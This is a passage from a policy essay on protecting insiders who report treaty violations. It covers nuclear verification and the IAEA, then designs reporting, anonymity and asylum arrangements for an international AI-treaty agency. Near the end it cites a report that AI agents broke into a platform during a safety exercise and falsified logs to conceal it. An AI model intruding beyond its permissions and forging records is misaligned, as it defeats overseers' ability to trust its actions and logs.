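Governments also worry, as the United States did during the Cold War, that reports will reveal military secrets to their rivals. Portnoy replied that much of this secrecy was already obsolete because satellites could photograph bases, missile submarines could survive a surprise attack, and deterrence required each side to know roughly what the other had.

He was right about the number of missiles but less so about their quality. In November 1969 the US secretary of state, William Rogers, said that neither superpower was sure what stage the other had reached with MIRVs. Portnoy quoted this to show why the two sides needed better verification. It also shows that both could still keep secrets.

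Supporters of reporting have a more general reply. They argue that a government that means to comply with a treaty loses nothing by granting immunity to people who report violations, because there will be none to report, and that only a government that is cheating or plans to cheat would object.

A promise that covered only true reports of real violations would not harm honest governments, but it would leave the engineer unsure whether she was protected. To be useful, the promise has to cover honest mistakes too, and those can harm governments that have kept to the treaty. In the earlier example, about four in five of the states with a credible report against them were honest. Suppose the engineer reports in good faith that her plant is making parts for a banned missile, when the parts are really for a submarine that the treaty allows. Her government has not broken the treaty, but it may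 still lose the secrets of its submarine.

How many legitimate secrets these provisions would put at risk depends on the treaty. Under a freeze on missile numbers, each side could still legitimately hide its guidance systems, launch codes and submarine routes. Under a complete ban on nuclear weapons, it would have much less to hide. The historian Alex Wellerstein, writing in the same UN volume as Ritchie (2022), in *Constructing verification*, finds that most nuclear secrets come from Cold War rivalry. The volume's editor concludes that most would be irrelevant under the 2017 treaty, though some would still need protection. For example, someone who sent a hidden bomb's blueprints to prove that it exists would also be sending instructions for building one.

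Reports are most likely under a freeze, but a freeze also leaves governments with the most legitimate secrets. This makes Khrushchev's condition look more reasonable, because he was refusing to let inspectors examine weapons he would be allowed to keep.

A treaty can reduce the risk by making the inspectorate destroy any technical detail it does not need and by punishing staff who pass it on. These rules should bind the inspectorate rather than the reporter, because a frightened person is unlikely to edit her documents well. Some risk would remain, so a government may object to the clause without planning to cheat.

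### Planted reports and the IAEA's outside sources

Portnoy and Rotblat both expected hostile states to send false reports, but an inspectorate could filter out many of them. No government appears to have objected to citizen reporting on these grounds, but several have raised a very similar objection about the IAEA.

The International Atomic Energy Agency used to concentrate on checking what states declared. After inspectors uncovered Iraq's undeclared nuclear programme in 1991, it began to rely more on other sources, including satellite pictures, published research and information from member states. Mian and colleagues call this an "all source" approach. The agency's statute says that members should provide information they judge helpful.

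The dispute was sharpest between 2012 and 2014, when the agency was explaining how it planned inspections for each country as a whole. Russia, the most outspoken critic, argued that the agency should base its conclusions on what its own inspectors established, not on intelligence from governments with an interest in the outcome. In 2014 the agency's staff responded with a long paper clarifying the approach. The member states passed a resolution welcoming the clarifications and noting the assurance that the approach created no new rights or obligations. The agency continued to use outside information, and some states still question whether its sources are neutral.

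Both sides can point to good examples. In 2011 the agency published evidence of nuclear weapons work in Iran, based partly on information from more than ten states. Iran called the material fabricated, but in 2015 the agency concluded that Iran had carried out a coordinated set of activities relevant to a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003. However, the documents that the United States gave the agency in February 2003, which supposedly showed Iraq trying to buy uranium from Niger, were forgeries.

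The Niger documents are also the best reply to the objection. The agency examined them, and on 7 March Mohamed ElBaradei told the Security Council that they were not authentic. An inspectorate that can check reports can catch at least some of the false ones. However, it cannot make governments heed its findings, and the war began twelve days after ElBaradei's statement.

The engineer's government will probably attack the source of her report before it discusses the contents. It can say that a rival's intelligence service wrote her letter, and she can't easily disprove this while she stays anonymous.

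### Open and closed societies

American critics could also complain that the arrangement would be lopsided. A machinist in Ohio could write to the inspectorate with much less fear than one in the Urals, so the United States would expose itself and learn little in return. Some of the writers Portnoy cited expected the opposite, but nobody had figures for the Soviet Union that could settle the question.

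A better reply is that an open society already reveals a great deal. Portnoy noted that the Soviet Union could follow American missile deployments through debates in Congress, budget requests, contracts and the press. The strength of the objection depends on how much reports would add to what is already public.

Suppose that a violation has 1,000 insiders, whether it happens in an open country or a closed one. Each insider has a 0.002 probability of reporting it in the open country and a 0.0002 probability in the closed one. Suppose also that other methods would expose 80 percent of violations in the open country but only 30 percent in the closed one.

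| | Open country | Closed country |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that other methods expose the violation | 80% | 30% |
| Chance of at least one report | 86% | 18% |
| Chance that a report exposes it when nothing else does | 17% | 13% |

If reports are the only way to detect violations, they expose nearly five times as many in the open country as in the closed one. When other methods are also used, reports expose about the same number of additional violations in each country. These figures are invented, and the result changes if the closed government frightens everyone into silence. Reports then add nothing there, and its leader can safely say he welcomes them.

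### Satellites

Governments that can photograph each other's missile bases from space may feel they no longer need informers. The superpowers' conduct is better evidence for this explanation than any statement about people who report violations. Philippe and Mian quote Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated the 2010 New START treaty with Russia, as recalling that a promise not to interfere with each other's satellites and similar equipment was among the earliest and easiest points of agreement. Philippe and Mian think both governments probably trust their own equipment and intelligence more than any verification they have agreed with the other side. A government also controls its own satellites but cannot control who writes to an inspectorate.

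In reply, Portnoy divided the development of a weapon into four stages: research, testing, production and deployment. Satellites and seismic stations are good at detecting tests and deployment. People who report violations are more useful during research and production, which take place indoors and need skilled staff. Finding a violation early gives other countries more time to respond, which makes cheating less attractive. Governments are also easier to talk out of a new weapon before they have spent billions on it.

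The 1972 agreement from the talks he was writing about relied on satellites for verification and did not limit MIRVs, the multiple-warhead missiles he had proposed as a test case. Both sides later deployed thousands of extra warheads. People reporting violations might not have changed this, because the United States was ahead in the technology and had its own reasons for keeping it.

Satellites also can't be the whole explanation, because states without them have made the same choice. Most states have never had spy satellites, and the non-nuclear members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty rely on the IAEA rather than inspecting each other. They should have more to gain than the superpowers from people who report violations. Yet when these states wrote the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, they left the clause out as well.

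### Asylum at each state's discretion

In 1977 the Soviet delegate asked whether anyone imagined that states would agree to admit all asylum seekers, including criminals. An arms treaty would not require them to do so. If the inspectorate certified 20 families a year and 100 states shared them equally, each state would take one family every five years, so Turkey's worry about mass arrivals would not arise.

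States have also given up some of this discretion before. Parties to the Refugee Convention may not send refugees back to persecution, and in 1969 African states agreed to extend that protection to people at the border, as Nigeria's delegate reminded the conference. Letting an international body choose who comes in would be new. Governments that dislike this could instead volunteer in advance to take people, as some do for witnesses at the International Criminal Court. The engineer would then have no claim on the other member states, but she needs only one country to take her.

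Discretion can also expose the host to retaliation. If Norway is free to refuse the engineer, her government will see admitting her as a hostile choice. The 1967 declaration says that no state should regard a grant of asylum as an unfriendly act, but governments regard it as one anyway. If the treaty assigned families by rota, Norway could truthfully reply that it had no choice and that her own government had agreed to the rule.

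## How an international AI agency could receive tips

No international body has the power to inspect AI companies or data centres, so an engineer who learns today of a secret AI training run has no international inspectorate to report it to. No governments are known to be negotiating one. The UN's scientific panel on AI only writes assessments, and the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI relies on reports from its member states.

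On a much smaller scale, the United States and China have agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, which the White House announced on 25 September 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). It was still a plan in November. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described it as a channel for rapid warnings about serious incidents.

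Nothing published about the planned US-China AI incident channel suggests that individuals could use it. Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect companies to report incidents to their own government, which would warn the other government if the incident passed an agreed threshold. This might work for accidents, such as an AI agent breaking into a foreign hospital's network. It would not work for an engineer reporting a violation that their own government had ordered, because that government would decide whether to send the warning. The same experts did not expect the two countries to discuss comprehensive AI governance.

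### What draft AI treaties offer

Writers on AI usually call people who report violations "whistleblowers". The fullest set of clauses on them is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants governments to halt the development of AI much smarter than humans.

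The treaty would ban training any AI system using more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, and would require approval and monitoring for training that uses more than 10^22. Anyone whose chips have more computing power than 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Some AI research would become illegal. A new inspectorate, the Coalition Technical Body, would check compliance with these rules.

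Article X deals with reporters:

- It covers anyone who gives "credible information" in good faith about an actual, attempted or planned violation, including contractors, suppliers and public officials. It also covers relatives and close associates who help or are at risk.
- Member states must prevent retaliation, which includes dismissal, blacklisting, criminal action, "visa cancellation" and restriction of movement. Mistreating a reporter is itself a violation of the treaty.
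- Non-disclosure agreements that would prevent such reports are "void and unenforceable".
- The inspectorate keeps "secure, confidential, and, optionally anonymous reporting channels", and member states set up domestic channels that connect to them.
- "Parties offer asylum or humanitarian protection to Covered Whistleblowers and their families", along with safe-conduct papers and secure transit.

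The proposal by Scher and colleagues is better than the Model Nuclear Weapons Convention in one important respect, because it explicitly covers families. Its protection also does not depend on the report being correct. But it leaves open which country has to take in the person who reports and whether that person may stay permanently. Scher and colleagues also left out rewards, noting that some would see them as paying citizens to defect.

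A more serious problem is that the draft protects people who inform "the coalition or a Party". This would cover a Chinese engineer who took her evidence to the American government and never contacted the inspectorate. China would call her a spy, and by the usual definition she would be one. Deleting "or a Party" would make the clause much easier for governments to accept, and reporters would lose little as long as the inspectorate's own channel worked.

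Three papers on how to verify AI agreements offer no treaty language as detailed as this. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes protecting people who report violations, "e.g., with asylum guarantees", and giving them channels "robust to intense state surveillance". It rates such programmes as highly feasible within a year. That seems right for the reporting software but optimistic for asylum, since states failed to agree on a convention on territorial asylum after a decade of work.

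*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests anonymous channels for reporting secret AI projects, and asylum for the reporter and their family. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes the channel in more detail. It proposes regular in-person meetings between employees and foreign inspectors, so that an employer cannot easily keep them apart. It also suggests rewards and asylum.

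### Channels that already exist

The closest existing example is in the European Union. Its AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act against the makers of general-purpose models, opened a reporting tool in late November 2025. Employees, contractors, shareholders and board members can use it (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). They can write anonymously in any official EU language and attach documents. A secure inbox lets them follow the case and answer questions without giving a name (European Commission, *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*).

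When the Commission launched its whistleblower tool for the AI Act, it warned that people who broke a non-disclosure agreement to make a report had no legal protection against their employer, and that the EU's whistleblower directive would cover them only from 2 August 2026, as quoted in Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act*. That protection now applies, but it mainly covers reprisals connected with work. The AI Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the AI Office probably has no authority over a secret government training run, which would matter most to a treaty.

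California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is narrower. It covers only employees of the largest AI developers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and protects them when they report catastrophic risks to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or within the company. An engineer who maintains servers would not normally qualify, although California's general employment law might protect her if she reported a crime to a public agency. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the narrow coverage to late amendments.

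The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover current and former employees and contractors throughout the industry. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it with five colleagues from both parties in May 2025, and it went to the Senate's health and labour committee. He tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

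The bill would fill a gap in American law. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, risking nearly $2 million in shares. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that ordinary American law protects people who report lawbreaking, but the dangers that worried him and his colleagues were not yet illegal. A treaty would partly solve this problem by setting limits, so that people could report a company for breaking them.

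The bill might be awkward, though, for someone who wants to contact a foreign inspectorate. It encourages people to report, among other dangers, security lapses that could let foreigners acquire American AI technology. A colleague could therefore report an engineer who sent documents to an agency in Geneva.

| Text | Who receives the report | Protection from reprisals | Asylum |
|---|---|---|---|
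| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | The inspectorate or any member state | From employers and states | Yes, with family |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | A channel that resists state surveillance | In general terms | Yes |
| *Verifying International Agreements on AI* | Inspectors, in person or anonymously | Mainly by hiding who reported | Suggested |
| *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* | Secure channels, some anonymous | Mainly by hiding who reported | Yes, with family |
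| EU directive and AI Act | The AI Office or national authorities | At work | No |
| California's SB 53 | State or federal authorities, or the company | At work, for some safety staff | No |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) | Mainly federal authorities | At work | No |
| US–China incident channel | The other government | None | No |

### An undeclared training run

Suppose a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues drafted is in force, and an agency verifies compliance. An engineer who maintains servers for a cloud company finds 1,000 H100 chips running at full load in a hall that the company describes as storage.

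An H100 chip can do about 10^15 useful operations a second when training a model, so 1,000 of them would reach the treaty's limit of 10^24 in less than 12 days. A missile programme lasts for years, but this violation could be over before anyone has read an insider's tip. Under the draft, a government accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the matter then goes to an inspection, the state has another 24 hours to admit inspectors. If the insider finds the chips on the fourth day of the run and takes three days to decide whether to report, the run will probably finish before inspectors get in.

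She should therefore report the chips rather than the training run. An unmonitored cluster of this size breaks the treaty whether or not anyone is training a model on it, and it is harder to get rid of than a computer file. The agency will still want to know about the run, because the finished model may be dangerous and someone will have to find its copies.

First she needs to know whether the chips have been declared. The company might have declared the hall to the agency in confidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes letting employees see some of what their employer has declared. A simpler method would be a page on the agency's website where she could enter a chip's serial number and learn only whether the chip is where its owner says it is. The agency would have to limit the number of searches, or foreign intelligence services would use the page to map the country's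 data centres.

### What she can show

Different kinds of evidence prove different things, and some are much more dangerous to collect than others.

| Evidence | What it can establish | How the agency could check it | Danger to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial numbers or delivery notes | Which chips are in the hall | Compare them with the register of chips and the maker's sales records | Moderate, if few people handle the paperwork |
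| Electricity readings | That something large is running | Look at the utility's records or infrared satellite images | Low, if many staff can read the meters |
| Logs of computing jobs | That it is a training run, and how big | Compare them with the logs on site | High, because systems record who opens a log |
| What colleagues told her | Who ordered it and why | Question other people | High, if only a few people heard it |

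One thousand H100s and their cooling use roughly 1.4 megawatts, about as much as a thousand American homes. Electricity use alone is weak evidence, because plenty of ordinary businesses use that much. Logs are stronger evidence, but both people and AI systems can forge them. VOA cites a Reuters report that hundreds of AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide it by falsifying logs.

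Serial numbers are the best place to start. If the register lists her 1,000 chips as being in a monitored facility on the other side of the country, inspectors can go there on a routine visit and find them missing. The agency then has its own evidence and does not have to mention her, or even the hall she named. This doesn't work for chips that the government hid before the treaty took effect, since they were never in the register. The maker's sales records might still show who bought them, although buyers can use intermediaries. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the US government put Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company accused of helping China obtain restricted chips, on a trade blacklist along with six other companies in the region. American agents had spent months investigating Megaspeed for suspected smuggling.

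A whistleblower who can safely open a log can calculate its *hash*, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters the file, and send only that instead of taking the log with her. If the company later gives inspectors a doctored copy, its hash will be different, so they will know that somebody changed the file, though not what it used to contain. The company may reply that she made up the string, so a hash is most useful when other evidence has already led to an inspection.

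### Sending it without a name

An online inbox like the EU's would probably protect someone from her employer well enough if she does not use a work computer. It is less safe against a government that can see which websites people visit. The domestic channels in the draft treaty have a worse problem, because the government under suspicion might run them. The agency could test these channels with invented tips, as Melman wanted to test the post with invented letters, but it should also let people bypass them.

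Regular meetings in person avoid the network. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. If each of them spent half an hour alone with an inspector twice a year, that would take 5,000 hours, or about three full-time interviewers, plus travel and interpreters. Meeting the roughly 70,000 people who attend the main AI conferences equally often would take about 40 interviewers. Because everyone would attend, nobody would stand out, and the engineer could hand over a list of serial numbers in a few seconds. Her government might coach people beforehand or bug the room, so the agency should choose the building and control who enters it.

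These meetings would have to include people who, like her, are not researchers, but Scher and colleagues' draft provides for interviews with researchers in restricted or neighbouring fields.

The agency also needs some reason to believe that an anonymous writer really works where she says. There are several ways to do this:

- It can ask questions that only an insider could answer, such as what is written on the door of the hall. This is easy, but the answers may narrow the search for her.
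- A lawyer can inspect her contract and tell the agency that she is employed at the site, without giving her name. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) recommends allowing tips through lawyers as well as an anonymous website. The lawyer has to be beyond the government's reach.
- She can use a *ring signature*, which the cryptographers Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Yael Tauman described in 2001 with leaks in mind. Each member of a group has a secret key and a matching public one. She signs her message with her own secret key and everybody's public keys. The agency can confirm that someone in the group signed it, but cannot tell who.

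The third method is the most elegant, but the agency would have to issue keys to everyone in advance, including technicians. The security service would learn very little from a signature that could belong to any of 5,000 people, but if only the 12 people with access to the hall could have signed, it would learn almost as much as from a name. A genuine employee can also still send a false report, perhaps because her government told her to.

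### Keeping secrets from the right people

A document that proves a training run took place may also explain how to repeat it. The agency does not need the model, the training data or the code, and it should tell people not to send them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests restricting reports and interviews to a narrow set of agreed questions. The engineer might be asked where the chips are, how many there are, how long they have been running and who controls the hall. If she sends code anyway, a small intake office should seal it.

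State secrets are harder to handle. The draft treaty allows lighter inspection of sensitive sites, so the hall might belong to an intelligence agency doing permitted work there under a special arrangement. The intake office would need to know about all such arrangements so that it could close the case without telling the engineer or the inspectors what the hall is for.

The larger difficulty is that the agency would have to share tips with governments. Under Article X, the inspectorate must protect a reporter's identity and disclose it "only when strictly necessary". But the same article requires it to give the United States and China everything it receives, and says it "does not filter or withhold information" from them. If the engineer works in either country, her own government could read her tip. Removing her name would not help much if only 12 people could have copied those serial numbers.

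The drafters may have meant the promise to reporters to take priority, but they did not write this into the text. A simple fix would be to exempt the intake office from the sharing rule and give governments only what inspectors have confirmed themselves. The two powers would dislike this, because the rule exists so that neither has to trust the agency. They might accept a delay instead, with the agency releasing the file, without the reporter's name, after the inspection is over and she has had a chance to leave.

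### What the agency can do, and promise

One tip from an unknown person is fairly weak evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes escalating responses to ambiguous evidence. The agency first asks for clarification, then investigates the suspicious site or staff more closely, and then uses more intrusive methods. In extreme cases, it demands that the state switch off some or all of its AI chips during the investigation.

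This order is sensible for most anomalies but wrong for the engineer's tip, because asking the government about the hall would give it time to move the chips and look for her. The agency should check the register and satellite images first. A demand to switch off declared chips would also not affect a hidden cluster.

The agency may not be able to enter the hall. The draft requires the Executive Council to agree by consensus before the agency can inspect a suspected site. The council's first members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention is much stricter, because its council votes only on whether to stop an inspection. The draft does allow routine visits to declared facilities without the council's approval, which is another reason to look for the missing chips at the facilities where they were declared.

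The agency should promise the engineer only what it can deliver by itself:

- It will confirm that it has received her report, and tell her when it closes the case.
- It will not try to find out who she is.
- If she gives her name, only the intake office will know it, and the office will tell her before disclosing it to anyone.
- It will keep a dated record of her report, which she can use if her employer dismisses her.
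- If she asks for help, it will certify her as a reporter and contact governments that have agreed to consider such people.

The dated record matters because the hardest question to settle after a dismissal is whether the report led to it. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said that the two were unrelated, and outsiders have little means of telling. A record would at least prove that the engineer had reported before being dismissed.

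An international AI agency can't promise a whistleblower that her government will obey the treaty, or that she will keep her job. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* found that between 57 and 67 percent of the whistleblowers in its sample suffered retaliation. Thirty cases are too few for a good estimate, and famous cases probably involve more retaliation than quiet ones, but the agency would still mislead her if it told her she would be safe.

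That paper also recommends paying reporters a share of any resulting fine. This could work when a company breaks a domestic law, but a state that breaks a treaty usually pays no fine, so an international agency would need its own reward fund or have to do without rewards.

### Which countries would take her

No country has offered to take in people who report AI violations to an international body. Scher and colleagues cite American precedents for admitting people with sensitive knowledge. A 1949 law lets the United States admit up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 law provided up to 750 visas for scientists from the former Soviet Union. These laws show that governments can act quickly to admit people they want. But the United States chose these people for its own purposes, and the engineer's government will accuse any host country of doing the same.

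This accusation is more plausible in AI because companies and governments compete for skilled staff. A large AI power that admits a leading researcher gains an employee as well as a witness. The agency should look first to countries that have no frontier AI company of their own and have already agreed to relocate witnesses for the International Criminal Court. A host could also require the researcher to stay out of restricted research, although the treaty would forbid that work in every member state. This matters less for a server engineer, whose skills are useful almost anywhere.

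Dismissal can also force people on work visas to leave the country. Suppose the engineer is an Indian citizen who works in California on an H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers. If her employer dismisses her, she normally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change her status or leave. If she has to leave, so do her husband and children, whose visas depend on hers. The company could therefore force the whole family to leave without the government's help.

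Asylum does not solve this, because India has no reason to persecute her for reporting an American violation, so she has no claim to refugee status. The draft treaty lists visa cancellation as retaliation, but nobody cancels her visa. She loses her right to stay because she loses her job. The treaty also forbids firing her for reporting, but she would have to prove that was the motive, and 60 days is very little time for a lawsuit.

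*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* suggests S visas, which the United States gives to informants who help with criminal or terrorism investigations. At most 250 a year are available for informants themselves, and a law enforcement agency has to apply for them, so an international body could not obtain one for a whistleblower. A provision of the H-1B visa law is a better precedent. It requires the government to devise a process that lets workers who complain about breaches of the programme's rules stay and look for another job. Congress could extend this process to people who report treaty violations and let them work for any employer while the agency checks their reports.

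But applying for such an extension would identify her. It would be safer to give everyone who loses a job at an AI company or data centre a longer period, perhaps a year, to find another. Most of the people who benefited would have reported nothing, so she would be hidden among them. It would also remove the temptation to invent a report to stay in the country. Changing immigration rules is politically difficult, though, and a government might resist doing it for thousands of people to protect a handful.

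### If AI systems do the research

All these arrangements can work only if somebody knows about the violation. The companies' own lists of contributors give a rough idea of how many people work on a large model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* reports 287 names for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's first Gemini models. If one insider in 500 would report, as assumed earlier, the chance of at least one report is 44 percent for a project the size of GPT-4 and 92 percent for one the size of Gemini. A secret project would try to use fewer people. Scher and colleagues quote the head of one of Amazon's AI laboratories, who would trust fewer than 150 people to build a frontier model.

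AI systems may reduce these numbers further. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that they are increasingly capable of software engineering and AI research, so a project may need fewer people. Someone may still supervise the AI systems' work, and that person can report a violation. But as the systems improve, one person may be able to supervise work that used to take ten people.

The usual reply is that models need buildings, chips and electricity, and people have to install and maintain them. The same paper suggests that some humans could remain as managers, as overseers and as data-centre staff even if AI systems can do all the engineering. How much this helps depends on whether the electricians know that they are looking at a violation. Suppose that automation cuts the research staff from 287 to 29, and that 300 other people build and run the data centre:

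| Who would recognise the violation | Number | Chance of at least one report |
|---|---|---|
| Research staff before automation | 287 | 44% |
| Research staff after automation | 29 | 6% |
| The same 29, and one in ten of the data-centre workers | 59 | 11% |
| The same 29, and all the data-centre workers | 329 | 48% |

If the inspectorate can teach data-centre workers what to look for, those workers could replace the witnesses that automation removes. The chip rule in Scher and colleagues' draft helps because it is simple. An electrician cannot tell whether a model's training has passed 10^24 operations, but she can see that a hall contains more than 16 chips of a certain kind and has no inspector's seal on the door. A treaty that limited only training runs would depend on reports from researchers, the people AI systems are most likely to replace.

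The reply works less well for small projects. A thousand H100s fit into about 125 servers and cost roughly $30 million, and a few dozen people could install them. Better algorithms would reduce the number of chips needed for a given model, and Scher and colleagues concede that work on alternative kinds of AI might involve only a few researchers and ordinary hardware. Such a project is the AI equivalent of the few bombs in suitcases, and reports from insiders are unlikely to expose it.

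*Verifying International Agreements on AI* also mentions the possibility of training AI systems to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. An AI system does not need asylum and has no family for a government to threaten. But the company could cut off its connection to the outside world or retrain it. The paper notes that someone would have to do this, and that person could report it. Such systems would probably also send many false reports, since a model with access to only part of a project may mistake permitted work for forbidden work. The agency could reasonably treat such a report like a sensor alarm and check the register of chips before questioning anyone.
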